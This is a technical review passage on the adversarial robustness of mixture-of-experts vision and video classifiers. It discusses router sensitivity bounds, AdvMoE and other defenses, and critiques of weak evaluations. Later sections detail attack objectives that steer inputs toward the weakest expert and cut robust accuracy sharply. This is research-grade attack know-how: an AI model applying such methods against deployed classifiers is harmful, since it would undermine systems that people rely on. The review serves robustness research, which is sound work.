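AutoPGD lowered accuracy only slightly more than the weaker attack did. On JFT-300M, Google's private image collection, it raised ViT-B/32's error from 74.4% to 75.7% at a budget of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255. The other models followed the same trend, and V-MoE kept its advantage. AutoPGD more than doubled the rerouting in the first layer, so the small extra drop in accuracy is decent evidence that rerouting in that layer is mostly harmless.

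Measuring each token's routing matters here because the number of tokens each expert handles can stay the same even when tokens are misrouted. *FaceMoE* (2026), a paper on recognising faces in low-resolution images, reports that its three experts each handled about a third of the tokens under three attacks, and concludes that the router is not sensitive to the attacks. But each expert would still handle a third if all of the first expert's tokens went to the second, the second's to the third, and the third's to the first.

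Puigcerver and colleagues also fine-tuned both ViT-B/32 and V-MoE on images attacked with a budget of 8/255. V-MoE again had the lower error over a wide range of attack budgets, and its routing generally changed less than before in all the MoE layers. Ordinary adversarial training made the routing more stable without a special term for the router. However, it also raised V-MoE's error on clean images from 17.8% to 49.8%.

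Another attack targeted the balance between experts. V-MoE trains with auxiliary losses that spread tokens evenly across experts, because an expert whose buffer is full does not process any more tokens. The attack tried to raise these losses along with the classification loss, but this gave the attacker no significant advantage.

This was a weak test because the auxiliary losses counted for little in the attack. Each had the same weight as in training, 0.005. One of these losses is the variance of the experts' shares of the router's weight, divided by the square of the mean share. If the router gave all its weight to one of the 32 experts, this loss would reach its maximum of 31 and add only about 0.16 for that layer. A classifier that guesses evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a classification loss of 6.9, so the attack could raise the total much more through the classification loss.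 The study also included no attack on the routing alone, such as the router attack of Wang and colleagues. An attack of that kind could probably push the change above 0.5.

### A bound on the model's sensitivity

Puigcerver and colleagues derived a bound that shows when a change in the gate matters. It applies to soft gating, where the output is f(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) and the weights pᵢ are a softmax over the experts' scores. Expert i's score is sᵢ · x, where sᵢ is a trainable vector.

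By the product rule, the gradient of the output has two parts:

∇f = Σ pᵢ ∇fᵢ + Σ fᵢ ∇pᵢ.

The derivative of the softmax is ∇pᵢ = pᵢ (sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ = Σ pⱼ sⱼ is the weighted average of the score vectors. Let Lᵢ be expert i's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Then

|∇f| ≤ Σ pᵢ Lᵢ + | Σ pᵢ fᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) |.

The first term comes from the experts' own sensitivity and would remain if the gate never moved. The second comes from the gate. With two experts, writing p for the first one's weight, s₁ − s̄ equals (1 − p)(s₁ − s₂) and s₂ − s̄ equals −p(s₁ − s₂), so the gate's term simplifies to

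p (1 − p) · |f₁ − f₂| · |s₁ − s₂|.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at ¼, when the gate is evenly split (p = ½). In the earlier toy model, the experts output +1 and −1, a difference of 2, and the gate's score has a slope of 10, so at x = 0 the term is ¼ × 2 × 10 = 5. The first term is zero because the experts ignore the input, so the output changes at a rate of 5 there. The rate is 3.9 at x = 0.1 and below 0.001 at x = 1.

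Because the factors multiply, the gate makes the model vulnerable only where its scores are nearly tied and its experts' outputs differ, as in the toy model. The vulnerability grows with how steeply the scores change with the input.

Puigcerver and colleagues showed that a mixture of experts can also reduce the first term, at least when the experts are linear and the routes are fixed. Suppose one group of inputs varies only in one direction and needs a slope of 3, while another varies only at right angles to it and needs a slope of 4. A single linear model that fits both groups has a slope of √(3² + 4²) = 5 in its steepest direction, but two separate experts need slopes of only 3 and 4. With E equally steep experts, the steepest slope falls by a factor of √E. The advantage shrinks as the groups' directions overlap, and because the routes are fixed, an attacker cannot target the gate.

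V-MoE uses hard gating, so the bound does not strictly apply to it. When two experts tie for the last selected place, the layer's output jumps by their shared weight times the difference between their outputs, so disagreement between experts matters here too.

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, studied how easily an input reaches such a tie. They modelled a perturbation as a continuous random walk and proved that it almost surely reaches a tie eventually, and that the first one it reaches is almost surely between just two experts. The chance of getting there by time t is at least

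2 (1 − Φ(r/√t)),

where r is the distance to the nearest tie, relative to the strength of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = 1 and t = 1, this is 32%. An attacker can head straight for a tie instead of wandering, and Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial perturbations may not fit their model.

They also removed the jumps by letting experts just below the cutoff contribute, with a weight that falls smoothly to zero. This used half an extra expert per token on average. In a small language model, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.5 to 34.4 on clean text and from 44.2 to 42.9 on an attacked version of the text. Perplexity was about a quarter higher on the attacked text with or without smoothing, so smoothing improved the model overall without making it noticeably more robust. This is what one would expect if the jumps rarely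 did much harm, though an attack aimed at the ties might give a different result.

### How far the experts are interchangeable

Puigcerver and colleagues hypothesize that experts are redundant near the router's decision boundaries, where their outputs are similar, and differ further away. If their outputs were the same everywhere, V-MoE would be no better than an ordinary network, but it is more accurate than the ordinary ViT-B/32.

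Their evidence that the experts agree at the boundaries is indirect, since they infer it from V-MoE's lead under attack and do not compare the experts' outputs there. Misrouting could be lowering V-MoE's accuracy somewhat while the model's extra parameters more than make up for the loss. Running the attacked images with the routes from the clean images would separate the two effects, but they do not report this experiment. If the error barely fell, the misrouting would be harmless.

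Riquelme and colleagues had already run a more direct test on a larger V-MoE, replacing one router at a time with one that picked experts at random. Two random experts out of 32 rarely match the original pair, so the routing change in that layer would be about 0.96, well above what the attacks achieved in the first MoE layer. Random routing did little harm in most intermediate layers, but correct routing was essential in the last two MoE layers.

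They then randomised the routing in several consecutive layers, starting from the bottom, and performance dropped quickly. Attacks change some of the routes in every MoE layer, so a layer that tolerates random routing when all the others work normally may not tolerate it during an attack.

The weights the router gives to experts may explain why early and late layers behave differently. In the early layers, its first and second choices get similar, low weights, so it only slightly favors one expert over another. The noise that Riquelme and colleagues added to the router's scores changed about 15% of its choices in these layers and 2–3% in deeper ones. The early experts may have become interchangeable partly because this noise kept sending them one another's tokens.

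In the last layers, experts specialise in small groups of classes, and the top-ranked expert usually gets nearly all the weight. Rerouting would do more harm there, but this uneven weighting makes it harder to achieve. In the two-expert bound, a small |f₁ − f₂| protects the early layers and a small p(1 − p) protects the late ones. The second protection is weaker against an attacker, who can look for the few tokens for which a late router weights the two experts similarly.

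Measurements on newer models mostly agree. *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced selected experts with ones that had narrowly missed selection. When the replaced expert was not the router's first choice, the cosine similarity between the layer's outputs before and after the replacement averaged 0.949 across four models (1 means the same direction). Part of this similarity comes from the first-choice expert, which remained in the sum. Replacing the first-choice expert changed the output more.

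Some newer models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that some layers with shared experts are robust even to uniformly random routing, because the shared experts produce so much of the layer's output. An attacker who controlled the router in such a layer would have little effect on what the layer outputs.

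### What redundancy costs

Puigcerver and colleagues point out that experts that agree everywhere waste capacity, and their own results show some of this waste. On JFT-300M, V-MoE became more robust as the number of experts grew to 16. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all the versions with more than two experts had about the same accuracy under attack, even though the number of parameters rises from 187 million with 4 experts to 981 million with 32.

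*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats overlap between experts as a defect and adds a training loss that penalises experts for responding similarly to the same token. This might make the model more accurate, but by the two-expert bound it also makes routing errors more harmful, unless the router also becomes more decisive.

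*Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), by Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues, suggests how much harm misrouting can do, although its experiment involved no attacker. They trained a small V-MoE whose routes came from a larger, pretrained network, the teacher. It classified 80.19% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 77.39% for an ordinary V-MoE of the same size. Accuracy fell to 74.84% when the routes came instead from a router that had learned to imitate the teacher imperfectly. Better routes had made the experts more useful but also more dependent on getting the right tokens.

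Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) describe the same trade-off mathematically in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*. In their model, the input's features are divided into blocks, one for each expert, and each input has a signal in one block and noise in all of them. A dense linear model uses every block and is exposed to all the noise, while the right expert uses only the block with the signal. The dense model and the mixture of experts have the same total number of parameters.

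In a small example, two experts with one feature each are used equally often, and the correct answer is the value of the signal. The signal has variance 9 and the noise has variance 1. The best dense model has a mean squared error of 1.64, compared with 0.90 for the experts. If the noise variance rises to 4 after training and the routing stays correct, the errors rise to 5.7 for the dense model and 3.3 for the experts. Sun and colleagues prove that experts keep their advantage under such extra noise if the variance of every part of the signal is more than four times that of the original noise.

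In Sun and colleagues' theorem on misrouting, a strong false signal added to another block makes the router pick the wrong expert. In the small case, with the noise variance back at 1 and a false signal twice as large as a normal one, the wrong expert reads only the false signal and has an error of about 39. The dense model also reads the true signal, and its error is about 26. Always answering zero would give an error of 9. Because their general formulas are hard to compare, Sun and colleagues conclude only that the dense model may do better in certain situations.

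Much of the theory assumes a perfect router. Sun and colleagues justify this assumption by proving that a simple classifier can learn nearly perfect routing when the blocks are distinct. Their proof covers only inputs like those in training, and an attacker can choose different ones.

They also compared real models on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise. At the highest noise level, a V-MoE classified 59.65% correctly and a dense vision transformer 46.57%, although the two were almost equally accurate on clean images. But the V-MoE received images of 384 by 384 pixels and the dense model only 224 by 224, so the gap may not come entirely from the experts. Random noise is much easier for a model to withstand than an adversarial attack.

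### Training a router to be consistent

Instead of relying on experts to agree, a designer can train the router to change its choices less often. Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers*, do this with a loss they call Pairwise Router Consistency. They alter each training image in two different ways, match up the patches, and push the router's outputs for matching patches together. The group's earlier Japanese poster, *摂動に対するスパース混合エキスパートモデルの頑健化* (2024), gives the formula:

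L = ‖S − I‖², with S = C Σ r(x⁽¹⁾) r(x⁽²⁾)ᵀ.

Here r(x⁽¹⁾) and r(x⁽²⁾) are the router's outputs for the two versions of a patch, the sum runs over the training data, and C is a scaling constant. The entry of S in row i and column j grows when the router gives high weight to expert i for the first version and expert j for the second. The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss is lower when both versions go to the same expert. Matching the ones on the diagonal also requires using all the experts, so sending every patch to a single expert doesn't minimise the loss.

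The poster reports how often the router's choices agreed between two altered versions of an image.

| Agreement between the two versions | Ordinary V-MoE | With the consistency loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same first choice | 63.04% | 75.78% |
| Same two experts, in any order | 45.44% | 58.96% |
| Same two experts, in the same order | 34.77% | 48.54% |

More than half of the patches in the ordinary V-MoE changed at least one of their two experts. On the scale that Puigcerver and colleagues use, that is a change between 0.36 and 0.55, similar to the peak under AutoPGD in the first layer of their model. The models differ, and these image alterations are far more visible than an adversarial perturbation. Still, V-MoE often reroutes patches even without an attacker, which may help explain why its experts tolerate rerouting.

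The consistency loss also made the classifier slightly more accurate. With one expert per token, ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.23% to 75.92%, just above the 75.84% of an ordinary V-MoE with two experts per token. With two experts, the loss raised accuracy from 75.84% to 76.27%.

These tests used ordinary image alterations, and Kada and colleagues also visualised the routes while gradually adding Gaussian noise. Neither the poster nor the project page reports an adversarial attack. Like RobustDet's triplet loss, this loss covers only the kinds of change found in its training images. One could extend it by attacking one image in each pair, much as Chen, Zhang and colleagues use attacked images to train the routers of convolutional networks.

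## Separating router failures from expert failures in image classifiers

A mixture of experts under attack can fail because the router picked the wrong experts or because the right experts made a mistake. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Yihua Zhang, Ruisi Cai and colleagues tried to measure how much each part contributes. They concluded that the two have to become robust together, and proposed a training method called AdvMoE to achieve this. In 2025 a separate group, Xu Zhang and colleagues, measured a different design and concluded that the experts are the weak part. Their results show that undefended experts are fragile, but show much less about the router, because the study's main attack missed many perturbations that another of its attacks found.

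### Robust routers with fragile experts

The AdvMoE paper turned ordinary convolutional networks into mixtures of experts. In each MoE layer, an expert is a subset of the layer's channels, by default half of them, and a router picks one of two experts for each image. The chosen experts form a pathway through the network, so the routers in effect assemble a small network for each image. Ten such layers would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pathways.

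Ordinary adversarial training worked poorly on this design. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the mixture had 45.57% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while a smaller plain network, the size of one pathway, had 48.12%.

To find the cause, the researchers first froze the experts at weights from ordinary training on clean images and trained only the routers, using attacked images. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 37.64%. A single fixed pathway, chosen for its robustness, reached only 20.04%, so choosing a pathway for each image helped a lot. But a small dense network with adversarially trained weights reached 47.68%.

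The 37.64% figure comes from PGD alone. Hard routing can keep gradients from reaching the gate, and this model's robustness depends entirely on its routing, so a stronger attack might well lower the figure. The paper gives AutoAttack results only for models whose experts were also adversarially trained.

The researchers then sorted the 10,000 test images by whether the attack had changed the choice of expert in any layer and whether the model still classified the image correctly. The routing stayed the same for 76.27% of the images, and 31.74% of all images had both unchanged routing and a correct prediction. The other shares below follow by subtraction, using the overall robust accuracy of 37.64%.

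| | Prediction survived | Prediction failed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing unchanged | 31.74% | 44.53% | 76.27% |
| Routing changed | 5.90% | 17.83% | 23.73% |
| Total | 37.64% | 62.36% | 100% |

About 71% of the failures happened with the routing intact, so the researchers conclude that robust routers aren't enough. The conclusion is sound, but the setup makes the experts look especially vulnerable because only the routers had been trained to resist attacks. The split between router and expert failures could be quite different in a model with robust experts.

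Misrouting seems to have caused some of the wrong predictions too. Predictions failed for 75% of the rerouted images and 58% of the others. If the rerouted images had failed at the lower rate, robust accuracy would have been about 4 points higher. This is a rough estimate, since the rerouted images may have been easier to misclassify anyway. The attack targeted only the prediction, so any change in routing was a side effect. An attack that targeted the routers' scores would presumably reroute more than 23.73% of the images.

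In a second experiment, the researchers kept these routers and adversarially trained the experts. More predictions survived the attack, but it now changed the routing more often, even though the routers' weights had not changed. This is probably because routers in later layers take features from earlier experts as input, so retraining the experts changes those inputs.

### Training routers and experts in turn

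The method that came out of these experiments, AdvMoE, treats training as a problem with two levels. Write φ for the routers' parameters, ψ for the experts' parameters and L for the training loss. The researchers then want to

minimise L(ψ, φ*(ψ)) over ψ, where φ*(ψ) is the φ that minimises L(ψ, φ).

They look for the experts that do best when the routers have fully adapted to them. The loss L comes from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. L is the usual loss on the clean image plus a penalty for the largest change in the prediction that an attack within the budget can cause.

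Finding φ*(ψ) exactly would mean retraining the routers after every change to the experts, so AdvMoE alternates instead:

1. Attack one batch of images with two-step PGD and update the routers, with the experts fixed.
2. Attack a different batch, using the updated routers, and update the experts, with the routers fixed.

Both levels minimise the same loss, so in principle their best solution is the same as that of ordinary joint training, and any gain must come from a better search. The gain was substantial in these results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

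| Model and training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | GFLOPs per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full dense network, adversarial training | 82.99% | 50.13% | 44.72% | 0.54 |
| Small dense network, adversarial training | 80.18% | 48.12% | 42.24% | 0.14 |
| Mixture of experts, adversarial training | 78.84% | 45.57% | 40.42% | 0.15 |
| Mixture of experts, AdvMoE | 80.15% | 51.83% | 45.13% | 0.15 |

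AdvMoE beats ordinary adversarial training of the same mixture by 6.3 points under PGD and 4.7 under AutoAttack. Its lead over the full dense network shrinks from 1.7 points under PGD to 0.4 under AutoAttack, and from 4.0 to 0.8 with a wider network, WRN-28-10. AdvMoE still does well to match the dense network with less than a third of the computation per image.

Training with AdvMoE takes about twice the computation of ordinary adversarial training, which might explain part of the gain. The AdvMoE paper doesn't test ordinary training with twice as many updates, but it does test every method when trained against PGD with 10 steps instead of 2. The ordinary mixture improved only to 46.79%, while AdvMoE reached 52.22%. So using more computation for the training attacks, at least, doesn't close the gap.

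Robust accuracy under AdvMoE dropped with ten experts per layer, and it fell well below the dense network's when eight or more experts each had fewer than half the channels. The researchers think that more pathways make the routers harder to protect and that very small experts lack the capacity to become robust. In a brief test on a vision transformer, AdvMoE raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 44.63% to 45.93%.

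It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from steadier routing. The researchers don't repeat their count of the four outcomes for the finished model or attack its routers directly. They compare each image's pathway with one fixed reference pathway and find that the similarity scores for clean and attacked images overlap more with AdvMoE than with ordinary training. But two pathways can be equally similar to the reference and still differ from each other, so the overlap is only indirect evidence that routing is steadier.

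*Divided We Fall* later retested AdvMoE, but the results are hard to interpret. A version trained for that study kept 44.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it kept 42.68% with 50 steps but only 8.13% with 100 steps and three restarts. The attack seems weak, because an undefended ResNet-18 also kept about 37% on CIFAR-10, where an effective attack should reduce accuracy to almost zero. The high scores are therefore little evidence of robustness. The 8.13% is more informative, since a weak attack can't make a robust model fail, but it applies only to the copy trained for that study.

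### When attacking the experts works better than attacking the whole model

Xu Zhang and colleagues studied a simpler kind of mixture. Their CIFAR-10 model has four experts, each a complete ResNet-18, and a router with one fully connected layer sends each image to one of them. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes, the experts are vision transformers. They trained both models on clean images, then ran the three component attacks with budgets of 8/255 and 2/255. The table gives the accuracy after each attack.

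| Dataset and attack method | Clean | Whole-model attack | Expert attack | Router attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 92.14% | 52.54% | 3.11% | 54.67% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 92.14% | 14.25% | 2.95% | 55.20% |
| TinyImageNet, PGD | 82.05% | 34.53% | 29.21% | 59.00% |
| TinyImageNet, AutoAttack | 82.05% | 14.24% | 26.11% | 58.95% |

From these numbers, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router, and they attribute this to the experts' greater complexity. But in the first row, the whole-model attack left 52.54%, while the expert attack left 3.11%. This is a problem because all three attacks apply their finished perturbations to the whole model with the same budget, so the whole-model attack could have chosen any perturbation that the expert attack found.

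So for at least 49% of the test images, the whole-model attack failed even though a successful perturbation existed. The model's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 3.11%. Zhang and colleagues say that a single mixture's robustness is the minimum of the three figures, but they describe this model as having 52.54% robust accuracy when they use it as a component of a combined classifier.

This may be partly because the router's choice of a single expert blocks the gradient. To check this, they ran a smooth version of the attack that computes gradients through a weighted average of all four experts. It lowered the whole-model figure only to 46.02%, still far above 3.11%. However, the smooth attack is weakened by targeting an average of four experts when the deployed model uses just one.

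Another possible cause is that the router keeps switching experts during the attack. Suppose PGD has nearly fooled expert 1 when a step makes the router switch to expert 2. PGD then has to fool a different network, and a later step may switch the router back. The expert attack avoids this by holding the routing weights fixed during the search. Since its perturbations nearly always worked on the deployed model, they must have either left the router's choice unchanged or fooled the new expert as well.

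The 3.11% is good evidence that these experts are fragile, as undefended networks generally are, because a successful attack proves a weakness. The 54.67% under the router attack is much weaker evidence that the router is robust, because an unsuccessful attack gives only an upper bound. The study's whole-model attack shows how loose such a bound can be. Even AutoAttack, which is normally stronger than PGD, left a slightly higher figure of 55.20%.

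Some of the router figures can't be measurements of robustness. After adversarial training, the TinyImageNet model correctly classified 70.77% of clean images but 83.81% of images from the router attack. Leaving the images unchanged would have been a more effective attack. The paper doesn't explain this result.

Zhang and colleagues also support their conclusion with a bound. Suppose that per unit of perturbation, expert i's score for the right class changes by at most Lᵢ and its routing weight aᵢ by at most rᵢ. According to their theorem, the prediction is then safe from any perturbation no larger than

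ε = m / Σ (rᵢ Mᵢ + aᵢ Lᵢ),

where m is the right class's lead over the next class, and Mᵢ, at most 1, is the highest score that expert i can give the right class. They argue that complex experts have a large Lᵢ, so robustness depends mainly on the experts. This is plausible, but they don't estimate either constant for their models. The bound also assumes that the routing weights change gradually, whereas the router in their experiments switches abruptly from one expert to another.

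The bound is also too generous, because it counts how far the correct class's score can fall but ignores how far a rival's can rise. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the lead is 0.2, but lowering the first and raising the second by slightly more than 0.1 each reverses their order. The safe ε should be roughly half as large. The second bound, for a combination of two models, counts both changes.

### Training the second-ranked expert

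Ordinary adversarial training gave the CIFAR-10 mixture 79.08% accuracy on clean images and 53.74% under PGD. Training was also unstable, with clean accuracy falling by over 20 points and robust accuracy by over 10 between epochs 80 and 90. Zhang and colleagues think the router had started sending attacked images to experts that were not yet robust. With a top-1 router, this training improves only the expert that receives the image, so the others can stay weak.

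Their remedy also trains the expert with the second-highest routing weight. The new loss for an attacked image x + δ is

CE(F(x + δ), y) + β · KL(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x)).

The first term is the usual classification loss of the whole model. In the second, f₂ is the second-ranked expert, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much its predictions differ between the attacked and clean images. The constant β weights this second term.

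The second-ranked expert is a sensible choice because it is the most likely to take over if the router's decision changes slightly. The router ranks the experts using the attacked image. If the attack swaps the top two, the new top expert learns from the first term and the old one from the second, so the experts on both sides of the router's decision boundary get some training.

The second term rewards an expert for being consistent, whether or not its answer is right, so an expert that gives the same answer for every image satisfies it perfectly. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 64.13% to 69.09%, but at β = 9 every accuracy they reported was 10%, no better than guessing. They explain that the term then dominates the loss and keeps the experts at the meaningless outputs they start with.

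At β = 6, the method raised robust accuracy from 53.74% to 69.09% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. With two experts per image, the gain was almost the same, from 54.65% to 70.05%. Because PGD had failed on the undefended model, these figures need to be checked with stronger attacks. Robust accuracy barely changed under the smooth attack, at 68.96%, but was only 54.36% under AutoAttack.

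| Training method | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | 52.54% | 38.90% |
| AdvMoE | 58.67% | 44.17% |
| Second-ranked expert | 69.09% | 54.36% |

The new method is still about 10 points ahead of AdvMoE in this design. Zhang and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for ordinary adversarial training, so it's unclear how much of the 15-point gain over that baseline is real. AutoAttack lowers all three scores by about 14 points, compared with 5 to 7 points for the ResNet-18 models in the 2023 AdvMoE study on the same dataset. PGD seems to be a particularly poor test of mixtures whose experts are complete networks.

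After this training, the expert attack leaves 75.71% under PGD and the router attack leaves 72.28%. Under AutoAttack, they leave 57.86% and 54.84%. The router attack is now the more damaging of the two, although the experts still contribute to failures under both. So the claim that experts are the weak part holds for a model trained on clean images, but not after training has strengthened the experts.

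The two studies agree that fragile experts cause most failures in a model whose experts were not trained on attacked images. The AdvMoE study found a larger role for routers partly because its routers can assemble many different networks from the same channels. The router in the 2025 design can only choose among four complete classifiers, so even a perfect router can do little if all four are fragile.

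### Adding a single gated layer

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced just one or two parts of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each with a router and several experts. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Each expert is either a single convolutional layer or a residual block, depending on the version. A residual block is a group of convolutions with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output.

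The extra experts made little difference to robustness when the network trained on clean images. They helped when it trained on adversarial images, most consistently when the experts were whole blocks. In ResNet-18, the best place for the experts was the second block of the last stage, and gating both blocks of that stage didn't consistently improve on this. Position mattered more than the type of gate. Using two experts per image worked better than using one, but using more than two helped little. Robust accuracy rose with the total number of experts up to about eight and then declined, perhaps because each expert saw too few images.

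The result also depended on how Pavlitska and colleagues spread images over the experts. Without some balancing, an expert that gets more images early in training improves faster, so the router sends it still more. This can continue until a few experts do nearly all the work, which is called routing collapse. One remedy is an entropy loss,

L = Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is expert i's average share of the routing weight over a batch. With four equally used experts the loss is −1.39, its minimum, and with one expert doing everything it is 0. This loss kept several experts active during adversarial training and gave the best robust accuracy. The switch loss, a common alternative from language models, failed to prevent collapse.

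Pavlitska and colleagues then switched off the gate and sent every image through the same expert. In models trained with the switch loss, some single experts were more robust than the full model with its gate. In the versions with 4 and 16 experts, the best expert kept roughly 25% accuracy under PGD, up to 7.5 points more than an ordinary ResNet-18. The gate was generally useful on clean images, but under attack it often failed to choose the most robust expert.

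The researchers suggest that collapse made a few experts robust by concentrating the adversarial training on them. But if the gate sends nearly everything to one robust expert, the complete model should be about as robust as that expert. Either the attack moves images to weaker experts, or the gate doesn't prefer the robust ones. Recording the routes of the attacked images would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers show routes only for test images during training. Comparing the complete model with its experts also requires a new PGD attack on each fixed expert, because perturbations made for the complete model might transfer badly. The researchers don't report whether they did this.

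If some experts are much more robust than others, an attacker has a reason to target the router and the experts together. Zhang and Wang, who both worked on the 2025 study that called the experts the weak part, test such an attack in *Robust CurveMoE* (2026). One expert in their new model resists ℓ∞ attacks, and another resists ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total change to an image but can alter a few pixels a lot. The attack uses an ℓ∞ perturbation to steer the image to the ℓ1 expert and make that expert misclassify it.

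To limit the damage, Zhang and Wang take experts only from candidate models that are reasonably robust to every kind of perturbation. By default, a candidate's worst robust accuracy must be within 2 points of the best candidate's. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, relaxing this limit to 10 points raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack from 41.96% to 47.53% but lowered accuracy under the steering attack from 38.18% to 15.67%. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.71% to 22.29% and lowered it under the steering attack from 14.58% to 9.74%. A designer who tested only with AutoAttack would choose the looser limit and get a model that is much more vulnerable to the steering attack.

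## Attacks that steer inputs to the weakest expert

A router attack can disturb the routing by pushing an input from its usual expert to whichever other one is easiest to reach, or it can steer the input to a particular expert that the attacker expects to fail. Wang and colleagues built both versions for video classifiers. Against an adversarially trained model, plain PGD on the router left 42.20% accuracy, their disturbing attack 23.52%, and their steering attack 18.13%. The chosen expert also receives the perturbed clip, so misrouting alone doesn't explain these drops.

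### How the attack chooses a direction and a target

The model classifies clips from UCF-101, a set of videos of 101 human actions. It has four experts, each a complete 3D ResNet-18, a convolutional network that processes several frames together. A small router sends each clip to one expert. After ordinary adversarial training, the model classified 49.78% of clean clips correctly.

Let R(x) be the router's weights for a clip x, and let c be the expert it chooses. The disturbing version, called the sensitivity attack below, looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

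CE(R(x + δ), c) + λ · MSE(R(x + δ), R(x)) / MSE(x + δ, x).

The first term is the cross-entropy, which rises as expert c loses weight, so it drives the clip away from c. The second term is the mean squared change in the router's weights divided by the mean squared change in the clip. It measures how steeply the router responds near x. This steepness also matters in the sensitivity bound of Puigcerver and colleagues. The constant λ balances the two terms.

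The attack also sets a separate step size for each frame. It keeps a running total of the gradients' sizes, in which older values count for less:

Vₜ₊₁ = β Vₜ + |gₜ|.

Here gₜ is the gradient for frame t, and β controls how fast old values fade. With a base rate α and a budget ε, the pixels of a frame with total V then move by

α ε / (1 + log(1 + √V)).

PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every frame equally far. Here, a frame with a larger total moves less, but the step shrinks slowly as the total grows. With natural logarithms, a frame with V = 100 still moves half as far as one with V = 1.

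The steering version, or guided attack, subtracts γ · CE(R(x + δ), u), where the target u is the expert with the lowest weight on the clean clip and γ sets the strength of the pull towards it.

Suppose the four experts have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 on a clean clip. One perturbation changes these to 0.30, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05, and another to 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.50. Both leave the first expert with 0.30, so the term that drives the clip away from it is 1.20 for both. With γ = 1, the new term subtracts 3.00 for the first perturbation but only 0.69 for the second. The guided attack's objective is therefore much higher for the second perturbation, which sends the clip to the fourth expert.

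The sensitivity attack already tends to steer inputs the same way. The sum of the squared changes in the weights is 0.155 for the first perturbation and 0.305 for the second, because shifting weight to an expert that had almost none changes the weights most. This may be why adding an explicit target makes the attack only 5 or 6 points stronger.

### Results against ordinary adversarial training

The table gives the accuracy that each attack left at four perturbation budgets. FGSM is the single-step predecessor of PGD.

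| Attack | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Router, PGD | 42.20% | 41.98% | 39.78% | 39.34% |
| Router, sensitivity attack | 23.52% | 22.31% | 21.98% | 21.65% |
| Router, guided attack | 18.13% | 16.48% | 16.22% | 15.82% |
| Experts, PGD | 31.98% | 29.01% | 26.26% | 22.97% |
| Experts, sensitivity attack | 28.11% | 25.59% | 22.08% | 19.89% |
| Whole model, FGSM | 30.00% | 27.25% | 25.05% | 24.29% |
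| Whole model, PGD | 22.09% | 17.58% | 15.71% | 14.84% |
| Whole model, sensitivity attack | 15.05% | 12.42% | 11.54% | 11.10% |
| Joint, without a target expert | 7.03% | 6.81% | 5.39% | 4.73% |
| Joint, guided | 4.95% | 3.41% | 2.75% | 2.54% |

Against the router, the sensitivity attack is 18 to 20 points stronger than PGD, and the guided attack is 24 to 26 points stronger. At 8/255, the guided attack does more damage than PGD applied to the whole model, although its objective uses neither the clip's label nor the experts' outputs. Earlier work on image classifiers found the router to be the more robust part, but testing with PGD alone would have suggested the same here.

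Some of the gain may come from shorter steps. The formula caps each frame's step at αε, which makes the search finer for all frames, and a finer search was enough to break RobustDet. In an ablation on the whole model at 8/255, the per-frame steps alone lowered PGD's 22.09% to 18.79%, the sensitivity term alone to 20.66%, and both together to 15.05%. Running PGD with a uniformly shorter step would show whether varying the step size between frames matters.

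PGD also looks weak in the study's transfer tests, which apply perturbations computed on one model to others. On the 3D ResNet that supplied the gradients, accuracy was 94.80% under PGD, 69.35% under single-step FGSM and 20.15% under the guided joint attack. PGD takes many steps, so it should do at least as well as FGSM on that model. The joint attack also transferred better, reducing accuracy on another video network, R(2+1)D, to 66.90%, compared with 85.61% for PGD.

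The guided joint attack, which adds the router's loss to the whole model's loss, reduced robust accuracy to 4.95%. The strongest whole-model attack had reduced it to 15.05%, a figure that overstated the model's robustness by at least 10 points.

One likely reason the router term helps is that hard gating can hide the route from the ordinary loss. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, work out the gradient for language models with top-k routing. Let sⱼ be expert j's score, gⱼ its weight, Eⱼ its output and h the layer's combined output. If the router selected expert j, the gradient of the prediction loss C is

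∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇ₕC · (Eⱼ − h),

and for every other expert it is zero. With only one expert selected, h equals Eⱼ and even that gradient vanishes. If the video router normalises its weights in the same way, only the router term gives the attack a direction for changing the route.

### How much of the harm comes from misrouting

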